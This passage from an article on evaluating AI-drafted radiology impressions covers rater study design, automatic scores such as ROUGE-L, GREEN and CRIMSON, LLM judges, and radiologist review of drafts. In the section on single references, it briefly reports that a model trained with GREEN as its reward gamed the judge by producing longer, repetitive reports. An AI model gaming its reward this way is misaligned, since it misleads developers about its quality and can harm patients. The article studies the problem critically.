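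Experts can still disagree when they count errors. In *RadMatch* (2026), they agreed less about the number of significant errors in body CT reports than about the total number of errors. Counting also puts long texts at a disadvantage, because more findings mean more opportunities for error, as *Can Jev Judge Radiology Reports?* (2026) points out. One error in a six-item impression gives a lower error rate per statement than one error in a three-item impression, but it may do the patient just as much harm. A study should therefore report errors per impression as well as per statement.

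#### Choosing cases where impressions can be wrong

Random samples contain many routine cases, which is why so many impressions receive full marks. Researchers should add difficult cases, such as nonspecific opacities, findings that point to different diagnoses and patients with several earlier scans. They should report the results for these separately, because a sample full of difficult cases can't be used to estimate how often errors occur in ordinary work.

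Whether raters prefer human or LLM reports may depend on how difficult the cases are. *Conceptual proposal for LLM-generated FDG PET/CT follow-up reports in melanoma* describes a small pilot study in which raters gave human reports lower marks as the cases became more complex, and tended to prefer the LLMs' text. The sample was too small to establish this pattern, but it suggests that results from easy cases may not apply to difficult ones.

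Researchers could also plant known errors. For example, they could show some raters the indication for the surgical patient in the running example, with "right basal pneumonia" as the impression. If most raters gave it full marks for correctness, high marks elsewhere in the study would be weak evidence that those impressions were correct.

#### Settling disagreements

Radiologists may disagree about a finding before they get to the diagnosis. The *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease* (2026) compared individual radiologists' labels with the majority's. Kappa was 0.81 for hiatal hernia, where part of the stomach has moved up into the chest, but only 0.48 for airspace opacity, the kind of finding in the running example.

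When two raters disagree, a third could review the evidence with them and decide whether one of them made a mistake. Sometimes both impressions will be acceptable, and the study should record that as a separate outcome to estimate directly how much disagreement is legitimate. Researchers should calculate agreement before this discussion, because afterwards the marks are no longer independent.

Later events can settle some cases better than another opinion can. A biopsy may identify a tumour, and a basal opacity that disappears within a day or two was more likely atelectasis than pneumonia. Raters should judge whether what the radiologist knew at the time justified the impression before they learn the outcome, so that a lucky guess doesn't earn full marks.

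#### Hiding the source when the lengths differ

The raters at Moffitt did not know who had written each impression, but one of the three was usually much longer than the others. They could have guessed that it came from a general AI model, and any opinion they had of such models might have affected their marks. The original radiologists may also have recognised their own wording. *Assessing the clinical applicability of large language models for microwave ablation guidance* did not use formal blinding because the researchers thought experts would recognise each model's phrasing and formatting. They converted all the answers to plain text instead.

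Recognising AI text may be harder than they assumed. In *The detectability paradox*, medical experts could tell human-written medical reports from machine-generated ones only about 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. But the difference in length between an impression of 34 or 41 words and one of 75 is easy to see when they are side by side.

Researchers could set the same word limit for every source, but this would hide clinicians' preferences about length. A study could instead have raters first compare impressions at their natural length, then compare impressions of about 40 words from every source for a different set of cases. If radiologists still rejected the general model's impressions in the second set, the problem would be the content or the wording. Raters should also guess the source of each impression, so that researchers can check whether the preferences hold when the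 guess is wrong.

#### Asking clinicians what they would do

Asking referring clinicians to write down what they would do next for the patient after reading an impression could give more useful evidence than asking them to rate its utility. Researchers could compare the answers with a plan made by specialists who had the full record. An impression that leads a doctor to give the surgical patient antibiotics for atelectasis has failed, even if the doctor found it clear.

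## Whether automatic scores can measure the synthesis

Ten clinicians rated 200 cases at Moffitt, and developers can't organise that every time they change a prompt. A program can score thousands of impressions overnight. Its scores can replace clinicians' ratings if they rank impressions roughly as clinicians would, although disagreement among clinicians limits how closely any score can match their judgements. Early results were poor. In the 2023 study where GPT-4 received findings, images or both, automatic scores disagreed with the radiologists' judgements.

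Most scores compare the generated impression with the reference impression, and the simplest of them compare only the words.

### Word overlap

ROUGE-L depends on the number of words in the reference ($m$), in the generated impression ($n$) and in the longest sequence that they share ($L$). $L/n$ is the share of the generated text that matches, and $L/m$ is the share of the reference that it covers. ROUGE-L combines the two:

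$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2 \times \frac{L}{n} \times \frac{L}{m}}{\frac{L}{n} + \frac{L}{m}} = \frac{2L}{m+n}$$

In their 2019 paper on factual correctness, Zhang and colleagues show the main weakness of automatic scoring with a patient who has a pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall). The radiologist's impression was "pneumothorax is seen. bilateral pleural effusions continue." One generated summary reports no pneumothorax, and the other reports one but uses more words than the radiologist.

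| Generated summary | $n$ | $L$ | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| "no pneumothorax is observed. bilateral pleural effusions continue" | 8 | 6 | 12/15 = 0.80 |
| "pneumothorax is observed on radiograph. bilateral pleural effusions continue to be seen." | 12 | 6 | 12/19 = 0.63 |

Both summaries share the same six words with the seven-word reference. The false one scores higher because it is shorter, and the word "no" lowers its score very little. The paper prints 0.77 and 0.44, perhaps because the figure shortens the texts, but the ranking is the same. A doctor who believed the higher-scoring summary could leave a collapsed lung untreated. *RadSEM* (2026) warns that overlap can also stay high when a report names the wrong side or calls an abnormal finding normal.

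Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Scores*, tested scores on 400 pairs of chest radiograph reports. In half of the pairs, the second report has a clinically significant error, and in the rest it differs from the first only in harmless ways. A good score should fall below some threshold for the errors and stay above it for the harmless changes. BLEU, another word-overlap score, classified only 19% of each kind correctly, even with its best threshold. Random guessing would get 50%, so BLEU must have tended to score the reports with serious errors higher than those with harmless changes, presumably because a harmless rewording changes more words than a missing "no" does.

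Researchers still rely on automatic scores. Sorin and colleagues used ROUGE and BERTScore in their 2026 test of retrieved examples. BERTScore compares words by their meaning in context, so it should tolerate synonyms, but in the test by Lu and colleagues it got only 24% of each kind right.

Word overlap also measures certainty poorly. If the reference is "Probable right basal pneumonia", the overcall "Right basal pneumonia" still has a ROUGE-L of 0.86.

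### Fact extraction

Zhang and colleagues proposed comparing facts instead. A program called the CheXpert labeller checks each text for a fixed list of $k$ observations and marks each as present (1) or absent (0). This gives a list of numbers $v$ for the reference and $\hat{v}$ for the generated impression. The factual accuracy is the share of observations on which they agree:

$$s(\hat{v}, v) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbb{1}[v_i = \hat{v}_i]$$

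The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the two values are equal and 0 otherwise. For the Stanford reports, the list had nine observations. The reference above has two of them, pneumothorax and pleural effusion. The summary with "no pneumothorax" differs from the reference on one observation and scores 8/9, or 0.89, while the correct summary scores 9/9. The ranking is now right, but wrongly ruling out a pneumothorax lowers the score no more than leaving out a slightly enlarged heart.

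CheXpert can detect 14 observations. Zhang and colleagues explain in Appendix A that they dropped any observation that was positive in fewer than 3% of the validation reports, because its scores varied a lot between training runs. They also dropped "Pleural Other" and "Support Devices" as ambiguous. Judging by the rest of CheXpert's list, the three observations dropped as rare at Stanford must have been fractures, lung lesions and a widened mediastinum. An impression could therefore leave out a possible lung tumour or a misplaced breathing tube without lowering its score. *Ran Score* (2026) makes a similar criticism of the label set of CheXbert, a later program for the same task.

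Another choice in the appendix matters more for the synthesis. CheXpert can mark an observation as uncertain, but Zhang and colleagues counted "uncertain" as "present" for simplicity. "Right basal pneumonia" therefore gets a perfect score against "Probable right basal pneumonia".

Zhang and colleagues also used the score to train their model through reinforcement learning. The model writes one impression with some randomness and another by always choosing the most probable word. Training makes the random impression more likely if it scores higher than the other, and less likely if it scores lower. They tried ROUGE-L, factual accuracy and a mixture of both as the reward. The results below are for the Stanford reports. Factual F1 is calculated for each observation and then averaged, so that a model can't score well by always reporting rare findings as absent.

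| Reward | ROUGE-L | Factual F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 46.6 | 55.9 |
| ROUGE-L | 49.5 | 63.2 |
| Factual accuracy | 48.0 | 65.9 |
| Both | 49.3 | 64.5 |

The factual reward raised factual F1 by ten points, but the ROUGE-L reward alone raised it by more than seven, which surprised the researchers. Word overlap therefore gives some information about factual accuracy, at least for a model as weak as this one. The original model wrote "no significant interval change" in 34% of its impressions on the development set, compared with 17% of the radiologists' impressions. Either reward would discourage this overuse.

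Two radiologists confirmed the gain. They compared 50 impressions from the model trained on both rewards with those from the original model, and preferred the new ones for factual correctness and completeness in 31% of comparisons and the old ones in 14%.

The gain was uneven. With both rewards, factual F1 rose from 69.5 to 82.9 for pneumothorax but only from 46.7 to 46.8 for pneumonia. A radiologist can see a pneumothorax on the image but has to infer pneumonia, so the training may have improved the reporting of findings more than the synthesis. This is weak evidence, because F1 for pneumonia rose by 5.7 points on reports from a Rhode Island hospital, and the gains for individual observations varied between training runs.

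### Matching terms and the links between them

Like Xie and colleagues' system for choosing between drafts, RadGraph extracts observations and body parts, the links between them, and whether each observation is present, absent or uncertain. It does not use a fixed list of observations. One type of link, "suggestive of", connects a finding to a disease, so RadGraph is the first of these scores that can represent a step in the synthesis. RadGraph F1 is twice the number of labelled terms and links that the two impressions share, divided by the total number in both, which is the same formula that Xie and colleagues use.

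Versions of the score differ in how they count the links. If only the terms "pneumothorax", "bilateral", "pleural" and "effusions" count, the false summary matches three of the four, because it lists pneumothorax as absent instead of present. It scores 6/8, or 0.75, and the correct summary scores 1.

RadGraph can distinguish "pneumonia" from "probable pneumonia", but it does not match different words that mean the same thing. Jeong and colleagues found that this can favour one model over another. They rewrote reference reports so that, for instance, separate mentions of the heart and the mediastinum became a single "cardiomediastinal silhouette". Scores on RadCliQ, which combines RadGraph F1 with other measures, then improved for MedVersa, which uses "cardiomediastinal" in 59.6% of its reports, and worsened for MedGemma-4B, which uses the word in 0.7%.

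Whether a model appears to have improved can also depend on which fact score is used. In *SDR* (2026), one type of training for an image-to-report model lowered the RadGraph F1 of its impressions from 0.224 to 0.160 but raised an F1 score based on CheXbert's labels from 0.755 to 0.778.

### LLM judges

An LLM judge reads both texts and lists the differences, so it can recognise "collapse" and "atelectasis" as the same thing. GREEN, from 2024, asks the judge how many findings match and how many clinically significant errors there are:

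$$\text{GREEN} = \frac{\text{matched findings}}{\text{matched findings} + \text{significant errors}}$$

*CRIMSON* also takes account of how serious each finding is. The judge, GPT-5.2 in the original version, receives the patient's age and the indication if they are available. It gives each abnormal finding a weight $w$: 1 if it is urgent, 0.5 if it needs action but not urgently, 0.25 if it needs none, and 0 if it is expected at the patient's age. It ignores normal findings. A matched finding earns less credit if the generated report has a detail wrong, such as the side or the size. Each significant error of this kind adds 0.5 to a penalty $E_i$. The score is then

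$$\text{CRIMSON} = \frac{1}{W_{\text{ref}}}\left(\sum_{\text{matched}} w_i \cdot \frac{w_i}{w_i + E_i} - E_{\text{false}}\right)$$

where $W_{\text{ref}}$ is the total weight of the reference's findings and $E_{\text{false}}$ the total weight of the false ones. A further formula keeps negative scores above −1.

If the pneumothorax is urgent and the effusions need non-urgent action, the false summary scores 0.5 out of 1.5. The table compares the two summaries on every score, assuming the programs and judges read both correctly.

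| Score | Denies the pneumothorax | Confirms it |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Factual accuracy | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| RadGraph F1 (terms only) | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| GREEN | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| CRIMSON | 0.33 | 1.00 |

CRIMSON's list of wrong details includes certainty and overinterpretation, so it can also penalise an overcall. Suppose the candidate impression is "Right basal pneumonia" and the reference is "Probable right basal pneumonia". The score would be 0.50 if the judge rated the difference in certainty as significant, and 1.00 if it rated the difference as negligible.

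CRIMSON's developers compared it with other automatic scores on 30 cases in which three cardiothoracic radiologists agreed how several reports should rank. CRIMSON matched the radiologists' ranking in all 30 cases, GREEN in 10, RadGraph in 5 and ROUGE-L in 2. But the developers built the cases around the same ideas as the score, such as ignoring normal findings, so the comparison is more a demonstration of CRIMSON than a test of it.

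### How closely judges agree with radiologists

*RadMatch* is a harder test, although it also comes from the developers of one of the scores. The company Raidium took 100 CT reports of the chest or abdomen and had Claude Opus 4.8 rewrite each one three times, inserting up to seven errors. Two radiologists from a group of four then compared each of the 300 rewritten reports with the original, without knowing which errors Claude had inserted.

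Across their 600 readings, the radiologists recorded 1,582 errors. Of these, 57% were hallucinations (findings that were not in the original), 14% were errors of certainty and 9% were omissions. The developers had intended every inserted error to be clinically significant, but the radiologists considered 71% of the hallucinations insignificant. An added finding is often something harmless, such as a small cyst. A score that only counts unsupported statements would therefore exaggerate the danger of many reports.

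RadMatch, the score, works in three steps:

1. An LLM splits both reports into single findings and gives each a level of importance, which depends on the indication. "No pulmonary embolism" is critical if the clinician asked about a clot.
2. The LLM matches findings that describe the same thing, even if they contradict each other.
3. Fixed rules and the LLM grade the differences within each match, including differences in diagnosis and certainty.

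The main score is the number of errors that involve a finding above the lowest level of importance:

$$\text{sER} = \sum_{e} \mathbb{1}[\sigma(e) \in \{\text{critical, urgent, notable}\}]$$

where $\sigma(e)$ is the level of the error $e$.

The developers measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of report pairs that the score and the radiologist rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. A tau of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.4 means they agree on 70% of pairs.

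| What the radiologists judged | ROUGE-L | GREEN | CRIMSON | RadMatch | Another radiologist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All errors | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| Significant errors | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| How well the impression answers the indication | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| Errors of certainty | – | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.59 |

RadMatch agreed with the radiologists on significant errors slightly better than they agreed with each other. That doesn't make it better than a radiologist at assessing errors, because two radiologists with somewhat different thresholds can each agree better with a consistent count than with each other. The radiologists' agreement dropped from 0.69 for all errors to 0.40 for significant ones, so what counts as a significant error is unclear.

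The bottom two rows matter most for the synthesis. Radiologists agreed quite well with each other on which impression best answered the clinical question, but even the best scores agreed with them much less. On errors of certainty, the second most common kind, no score agreed with the radiologists more than very slightly. This comparison is a little unfair, because each score was a single number for the whole report instead of a count of certainty errors, and the three versions differed in that count for only 40 of the 100 original reports. But developers usually look at a single number, and they could not tell from it that a model had started to turn "probable" into fact.

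*RadMatch* reports results for 60 impressions and their generated versions from a separate set of chest radiograph reports. For significant errors, the RadMatch score had a tau of 0.46, compared with 0.17 for CRIMSON, 0.11 for GREEN and 0.06 for ROUGE-L. CRIMSON and GREEN did worse on these impressions than on findings sections from the same collection.

A better LLM may not make automatic scores agree more closely with radiologists. RadMatch agreed with radiologists about equally well whether the judge was GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemma 4 31B, an open model that runs on two consumer graphics cards. Asking Gemma directly for the number of significant errors worked about as well as RadMatch's three-step procedure, but the longer procedure lets someone check its decisions. When radiologists did so for 60 reports, they confirmed 93.6% of the errors it had counted, but agreed that only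 75 of the 100 errors it had called significant were significant.

#### Harmless differences

LLM judges often treat harmless differences as significant. Lu and colleagues asked eight LLMs directly whether the differences in their 400 pairs were significant. GPT-5.1 caught 98.5% of the significant errors but recognised only 42.5% of the harmless variations as harmless. The figures for Gemini 3 Pro were 94.0% and 57.5%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the exception, with 91.5% and 84.0%.

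They also tried having the LLM list the differences first and then judge each one separately. This helped GPT-5.1, which now recognised 69.5% of the harmless variations, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell to 51.0%. A procedure that improves one judge therefore may not improve another. All these models are about a year old, so the percentages may be out of date.

A judge that is too severe may be acceptable for flagging drafts that a person will check. It is less suitable for comparing two models, because the model that happens to write more like the reference will seem safer.

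#### Beyond chest radiographs

Most of these judges were first developed for chest radiographs. Bologna, Corbeil and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation across Modalities*, tested them on 444 pairs of reports covering nine types of imaging, each with an expert's mark from 0 to 5. With GPT-4.1 mini as the judge, GREEN had a tau of 0.420 and CRIMSON 0.218. VERT, a simpler prompt that asks for an overall accuracy score as well as error counts, reached 0.447.

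This contradicts *RadMatch*, where CRIMSON did better than GREEN. One likely reason is that a score such as GREEN depends on both the prompt and the model that runs it. At least some of the GREEN results in *RadMatch* come from the small model that GREEN's developers released, whereas Bologna and colleagues gave the prompt to larger general models. A paper that reports a GREEN score should therefore name the model that produced it.

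Longer reasoning did not reliably help. With the GREEN prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 had a tau of 0.449 at low reasoning effort and 0.200 at high effort. Fine-tuning helped only on reports from the collection used for training. Bologna and colleagues trained a version of Qwen3-30B on expert marks, and it reached 0.578 on other reports from the same collection, the best result in the paper, but 0.185 on a different collection of chest radiographs. Models that draft impressions also did worse when used at a second hospital.

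The judges were also worse at counting omissions than false findings. Bologna and colleagues had GPT-4.1 remove one, two or three findings from reports, or add as many false ones. The judges found most of the false findings, but they undercounted the omissions when more than one finding was missing. A developer who relied on their counts would underestimate omissions, the most common fault Zhang and colleagues found in their first model.

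### The problem with one reference

All of these scores treat the reference as the right answer. Jeong and colleagues tested how the scores change when only the reference's style changes, using the rewritten reports that radiologists had almost always judged clinically equivalent. In one example, a model missed a harmless granuloma but correctly reported that the lining of the lungs was normal. Its GREEN score was 0.833, consistent with five matches and one significant error. With a rewritten reference that summed up the normal findings in a more general phrase, the judge counted no matches and the score fell to 0.

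Rewriting the reference reports can reverse a comparison between models. By RadCliQ score against the original references, the image-to-report model Libra was significantly better than CheXOne, another such model. Across 12 kinds of rewritten references, Libra was significantly better on two, worse on six and tied on four. CRIMSON was the most stable score overall, partly because it ignores normal findings.

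These references all contained the same diagnosis. The synthesis is harder to score, because two radiologists can reach different conclusions for good reasons. Suppose the radiologist overcalled the surgical patient in the running example by writing "Right basal pneumonia". A model could repeat the mistake or write the better impression from the earlier section on diagnosis.

| Generated impression | ROUGE-L | Factual accuracy |
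|---|---|---|
| "Right basal pneumonia" | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| "Right basal opacity, probably atelectasis after recent surgery; pneumonia less likely" | 0.43 | 0.78 |

The factual accuracy score is calculated on the assumption that CheXpert marks the opacity, atelectasis and pneumonia as present or uncertain. An LLM judge would probably do no better, because it is told to list differences from the reference. It might record atelectasis as a false finding and "less likely" as an error of certainty. *RadMatch* notes that an unsupported claim may be a true finding that the radiologist left out, as happened with many lung nodules at one hospital.

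A model trained on such a score may also learn to exploit the judge. *RadMatch* cites a project that used GREEN as a training reward and got reports up to 2.5 times longer, mostly through repetition.

Jeong and colleagues recommend scoring against several equivalent references and reporting how much the results vary. This would account for differences in style but not for a wrong diagnosis in the original reference, because every rewritten version would repeat it. To address wrong diagnoses, several radiologists would have to write impressions independently, and the score could accept any impression that a panel considered justified.

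Researchers can also check the reference itself. In *A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (2026), two radiologists graded the original findings of 97 examinations against the images, using the same rubric as for the generated reports. *RadRef* (2026) needs no reference because it compares the report with the image, and it agreed with radiologists' rankings in 73.1% of cases. It might detect an opacity that the original radiologist missed, but it can't check from a radiograph whether the patient had a fever.

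### Scores based on the findings

On the summary view, the obvious alternative is to check the impression against the findings. Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Guarantees for Clinical Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Formal Verification*, do this with formal logic. They tested image-to-report models, but the check uses only text:

1. An LLM converts the findings into a list of yes-or-no facts. Anything the findings don't mention counts as "no".
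2. GPT-5.2 drafts rules for which facts are enough to establish a diagnosis, and clinicians correct them.
3. A program called a solver tests whether the facts and rules could all be true while the diagnosis is false. If that is impossible, the findings entail the diagnosis.

If $D$ is the set of diagnoses in the impression and $E$ the set that the findings entail, the two scores are

$$\text{Soundness} = \frac{|E \cap D|}{|D|} \qquad \text{Completeness} = \frac{|E \cap D|}{|E|}$$

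Soundness falls when the impression contains an unsupported diagnosis, and completeness falls when it omits one that the findings establish. Both scores can be high even when word overlap is low. MedGemma-27B's impressions had a ROUGE-L of only 0.038 (on a scale from 0 to 1), but a soundness of 0.98 and the highest completeness of the seven models, 0.97.

Singh and colleagues then deleted every diagnosis that the findings did not entail. On one collection of radiographs, this raised MedGemma-27B's precision (the share of its diagnoses that were correct) by 17.8 percentage points and lowered its recall (the share of the patients' diagnoses that it caught) by 3.3 points. On another collection, the filter removed many correct diagnoses, lowering recall by 6.0 points, and raised precision by only 0.2 points.

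The running example shows why. Rules that allow "pneumonia" to follow from an opacity accept it for the surgical patient, while rules that don't allow it reject even "probable pneumonia" for the patient with a fever. Adding the indication to the facts would help separate the two patients, but a yes-or-no rule still can't represent a probability of 82%. "Patchy opacity at the right lung base" would pass any such test because it contains no diagnosis. Xie and colleagues' experiment had already suggested that closeness to the findings is the wrong target.

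A more flexible check is to have an LLM grade the reasoning between the findings and the impression. In *UR²-MLLM*, GPT-4o graded this from 1 to 5, where 5 means the model's stated reasoning supports every claim in the impression. The average grades for three sets of 50 outputs were between 2.06 and 2.18. This method accepts an inference if the model explains it, but good reasoning from a false premise would also get a high grade, so the grade is useful only alongside a check of the facts.

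### Checklists for each case

A checklist can accept more than one good impression. For the surgical patient, radiologists who had read the findings and the indication could agree on these questions before seeing any drafts:

- Does the impression mention the right basal opacity?
- Does it include atelectasis as a likely cause?
- Does it avoid stating pneumonia as a fact?
- Does it avoid claiming a change from an earlier radiograph?

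"Right basal pneumonia" would fail at least two of these, whoever wrote it, and the longer impression would pass all four. An impression that listed aspiration as a further possibility would also pass.

Yes-or-no questions also make judges more consistent. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) cites Lee and colleagues, who found that splitting a general rating into such questions raised the average agreement between judges by 0.45 across 12 judge models. But it also cites Ruan and colleagues, who found that covering the items on a checklist was only weakly related to accuracy. Models covered more than two-thirds of the items on average, yet the best had an F1 score of only 33.4 out of 100. For example, a model can cover an item by mentioning pneumonia but be wrong about how likely it is.

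The questions therefore also need to cover what the impression should avoid. *RadSEM* points out that a score based only on covering key points doesn't penalise unsupported additions. A model could satisfy a checklist of key points by listing every disease that might cause an opacity.

Scores also depend on where the questions come from. The diagnosis task of *ExpertLongBench* (2025) includes items about reasoning only when the human reference contains that reasoning, so alternative reasoning gets no credit. *ReportQA* (2026) generates questions from information that an LLM has extracted from reports, then scores a generated report by whether another LLM can use it to answer them. This measures how much information the generated report conveys, but it also depends on what the original reports say.

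*CLR-voyance* (2026) takes an approach that would suit the synthesis better. An LLM writes each checklist using information about what later happened to the patient, but is instructed to include only items that the earlier record could support. This could expose a mistake in the original impression without requiring anyone to have predicted the outcome. Hindsight may still influence which items the LLM chooses, so radiologists should check them.

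Writing questions for each patient would take too long for tens of thousands of reports, but it would be manageable for a few hundred difficult cases. Developers could reuse the questions for every new version of a model.

### The confirmed diagnosis

Biopsy results and follow-up can provide a reference answer that doesn't depend on the original radiologist's opinion. *DDX-TRACE* (2026) uses the final diagnosis of published Eurorad cases, and *MedReaMM* (2026) uses coded diagnoses. This avoids rewarding the radiologist's mistakes, but a score based only on whether the diagnosis was right would reward lucky guesses. For example, it would give full credit for guessing "Right basal pneumonia" in the one in four surgical patients with an opacity who have pneumonia.

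A score for probabilities avoids this if it covers enough patients. The Brier score is the average of $(p - o)^2$, where $p$ is the probability the impression gives to a disease and $o$ is 1 if the patient had it and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. Here is what a model would score if it called pneumonia "less likely" in all 240 surgical patients with an opacity, using the probability that the Memorial Sloan Kettering lexicon gives for that phrase.

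| Impression | Probability | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| "Pneumonia" | 100% | 0.75 |
| "No pneumonia" | 0% | 0.25 |
| "Pneumonia less likely" | 25% | 0.19 |

The calibrated impression has the best score, even though it never gives a definite answer. A model that could use other details to separate the 60 patients with pneumonia from the other 180 would do better still. This score is the only one discussed here that directly rewards a justified "probable". But it requires either an agreed conversion from words to probabilities or a model that outputs its probabilities separately for the test.

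Like the teaching cases, patients with a confirmed diagnosis are unusual. For patients without one, researchers could have specialists review the later scans, blood tests and response to treatment, and exclude or mark the cases that remain unclear. They should also avoid giving too much credit for long lists of diagnoses, because an impression with ten diagnoses would be of little use to the surgical patient's doctor. One criterion in *MedReaMM* gives credit if the right diagnosis is anywhere in a model's top ten, and most models still got less than half of its difficult cases right.

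A score based only on the main diagnosis doesn't measure much of the impression. A patient with pneumonia may also have a misplaced breathing tube or need another radiograph in six weeks, and the score would be the same whether or not the impression mentioned either.

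## Whether review before signing catches the errors

If a draft impression omits a misplaced breathing tube, the omission harms nobody as long as the radiologist corrects it before signing. Hospitals that use drafting tools rely on radiologists to catch such errors, so the safety of the tools depends partly on how well radiologists check text they did not write.

The case for relying on review is stronger here than for many other uses of AI, because the radiologist has just looked at the images and dictated the findings, and the draft is often only 30 or 40 words long. The radiologist is therefore the person best placed to notice that "left" should be "right", or that the draft calls an opacity "unchanged" when the patient has never had a radiograph before. Radiologists also make mistakes when they write impressions themselves, so it is fair to compare reviewed drafts with those impressions.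 A draft may also remind a radiologist of a nodule they dictated a few minutes earlier and then forgot.

Critics reply that busy people check fluent text badly, especially if the last fifty drafts were fine. Automation bias is excessive reliance on a machine's suggestions. Huang, Zhu and Ni (2026), in *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, warn that it can weaken human checking, particularly when a suggestion is complex to verify. Even a short impression can be complex to verify, because a full check means doing the synthesis again. A radiologist who checks fully saves only the dictation, and can save more time only by checking less.

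The radiologist reviewing a draft may also lack the information that would expose an error. If the draft for the surgical patient in the running example is "Right basal pneumonia" and the request form doesn't mention the operation, the radiologist has little reason to object and might have written the same thing. Review should therefore be better at catching slips, such as a wrong side, than wrong conclusions that the radiologist finds plausible.

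### Drafts in daily use

*Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* describes a week-long trial in routine work at University Hospital Bonn in July 2025. The 22 radiologists, 17 of them residents, could use ten ready-made prompts with DeepSeek-R1, an open model running on the hospital's own server. The prompt for impressions asked for a "synthesis, not a copy" that answered the clinical question, but banned speculation and restricted the model to the report text. These instructions are hard to reconcile. A strict reading would stop the model from turning "patchy opacity" into "probable pneumonia" for a patient with a fever, but a loose reading would allow it.

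The radiologists gave the generated impressions a median of 6 out of 10 for quality and 5 for ease of editing, compared with 9.5 and 10 for translations. Of the 16 who used the impression prompt, three reported critical errors, and two of them saw more than one. A critical error was an invention, omission or false statement that could have harmed a patient if nobody had corrected it. The study's conclusion that impressions had the most critical errors is shaky, because only five people used the prompt for restructuring CT reports and one of them also saw a critical error. Nobody reported critical errors in translations or in reports simplified for patients.

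These were the errors that radiologists noticed. No independent panel checked the drafts afterwards, so the trial can't show how many errors the radiologists missed. The results also count users instead of drafts, so there is no error rate per impression. DeepSeek-R1 is now old, and newer models presumably make fewer critical errors. That should help patients, but it could also make reviewers less alert.

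Users estimated that the impression prompt saved them a median of three minutes per use. This is far more than the half minute reported for MIRA, and users may misjudge how long they would have taken without the prompt.

A systematic review by Huang and colleagues includes 101 studies published up to May 2026, but only 11 are about writing impressions from findings or reports. Most of the others tested image-to-report systems. Five of the 101 were prospective or took place in real clinical work, and the reviewers judged none to have a low risk of bias. They could not combine any results, because no two studies measured the same outcome in a comparable way. They also excluded preprints, so their review probably lags behind the newest models.

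The review's main figures on editing impressions come from the reader study by Serapio and colleagues, in which generated impressions took slightly, but not significantly, longer to edit than originals. Huang and colleagues present this as a sign that drafting tools can add to the workload. However, the study compared editing a draft with editing a colleague's finished impression, not with writing one from scratch. A radiologist who takes half a minute to dictate an impression could still save time by editing a draft in 18 seconds, the study's average. The radiologists in the study also could not see the images, so it did not test the kind of review that defenders of the tools have in mind.

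Another study in the review found that AI assistance with brain MRI cut reading time from 61 to 53 seconds and improved diagnostic performance. Junior radiologists benefited more. Saving time in one part of the work may therefore add time in another, and neither figure measures how many errors remain after signing.

### Fewer edits, more errors left

A radiologist might make few changes because the draft is good or because the review was careless, so edit counts alone are hard to interpret. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025) also had other doctors assess the edited texts. These were hospital courses, the part of a discharge summary that describes what happened during the patient's stay.

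Ten residents each had ten minutes to read a patient's record and three minutes to improve a summary of the hospital course, without knowing whether the patient's own doctors or an LLM tool had written it. They changed 31.5% of the LLM's text and 44.8% of the doctors'. For each of the 100 patients, two senior doctors then compared the edited versions. They found the LLM-based versions more complete, but also more likely to contain false or invented statements. On accuracy, they rated the doctors' version better in 52 of the 200 comparisons and the LLM-based version better in 19, and found no difference in the other 129.

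Most of the 52 differences were slight, and the senior doctors attributed many of the false statements to awkward wording or events in the wrong order. Still, the texts the residents edited less ended up with more errors. The LLM's drafts may have contained more errors to begin with, or errors that were harder to spot in three minutes. Trust in AI can't explain the result, because the residents didn't know which drafts the LLM had written.

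The residents had to check a summary of several days of notes. A radiologist has an easier job because the text is much shorter and they dictated the findings themselves. The tool also used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now very old. The result is a good reason to test whether errors survive review in radiology, but it can't be used to estimate how many do.

The most direct test would be to plant errors in drafted impressions and count how many of these errors radiologists correct before signing. The errors should include overcalls and omissions as well as findings placed on the wrong side. A control group should write impressions for the same cases without a draft, so that researchers can distinguish mistakes caused by the draft from those radiologists would have made anyway.

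Review by a senior colleague is the closest human equivalent. At a hospital in Kunming, China, junior radiologists draft the reports and senior ones review them. For *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), two senior radiologists checked 95,582 of the hospital's reports and found an error visible from the text alone in 4.6% of them. Some errors were serious, such as an impression that contradicted the findings, while others were typing mistakes or wrongly numbered lines. Review by an experienced radiologist evidently lets some errors through, even obvious ones, though the study does not show how many the routine review had already removed.

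### How many alarms are right

If people miss errors, a program could proofread the report before the radiologist signs it. How useful the program is depends on its sensitivity (the share of faulty reports it flags), its specificity (the share of correct reports it does not flag) and how common errors are.

Suppose 3% of reports contain an error, and the program has a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95%. Out of 2,000 reports, the results would be:

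| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report has an error | 51 | 9 | 60 |
| Report has no error | 97 | 1,843 | 1,940 |
| Total | 148 | 1,852 | 2,000 |

Only 51 of the 148 flags are right, or about one in three. The program wrongly flags just 5% of the correct reports, but there are so many of them that the false alarms outnumber the real errors. In general, if $p$ is the share of reports with an error, the share of flags that are right (the positive predictive value, or PPV) is

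$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times p}{\text{sensitivity} \times p + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - p)}$$

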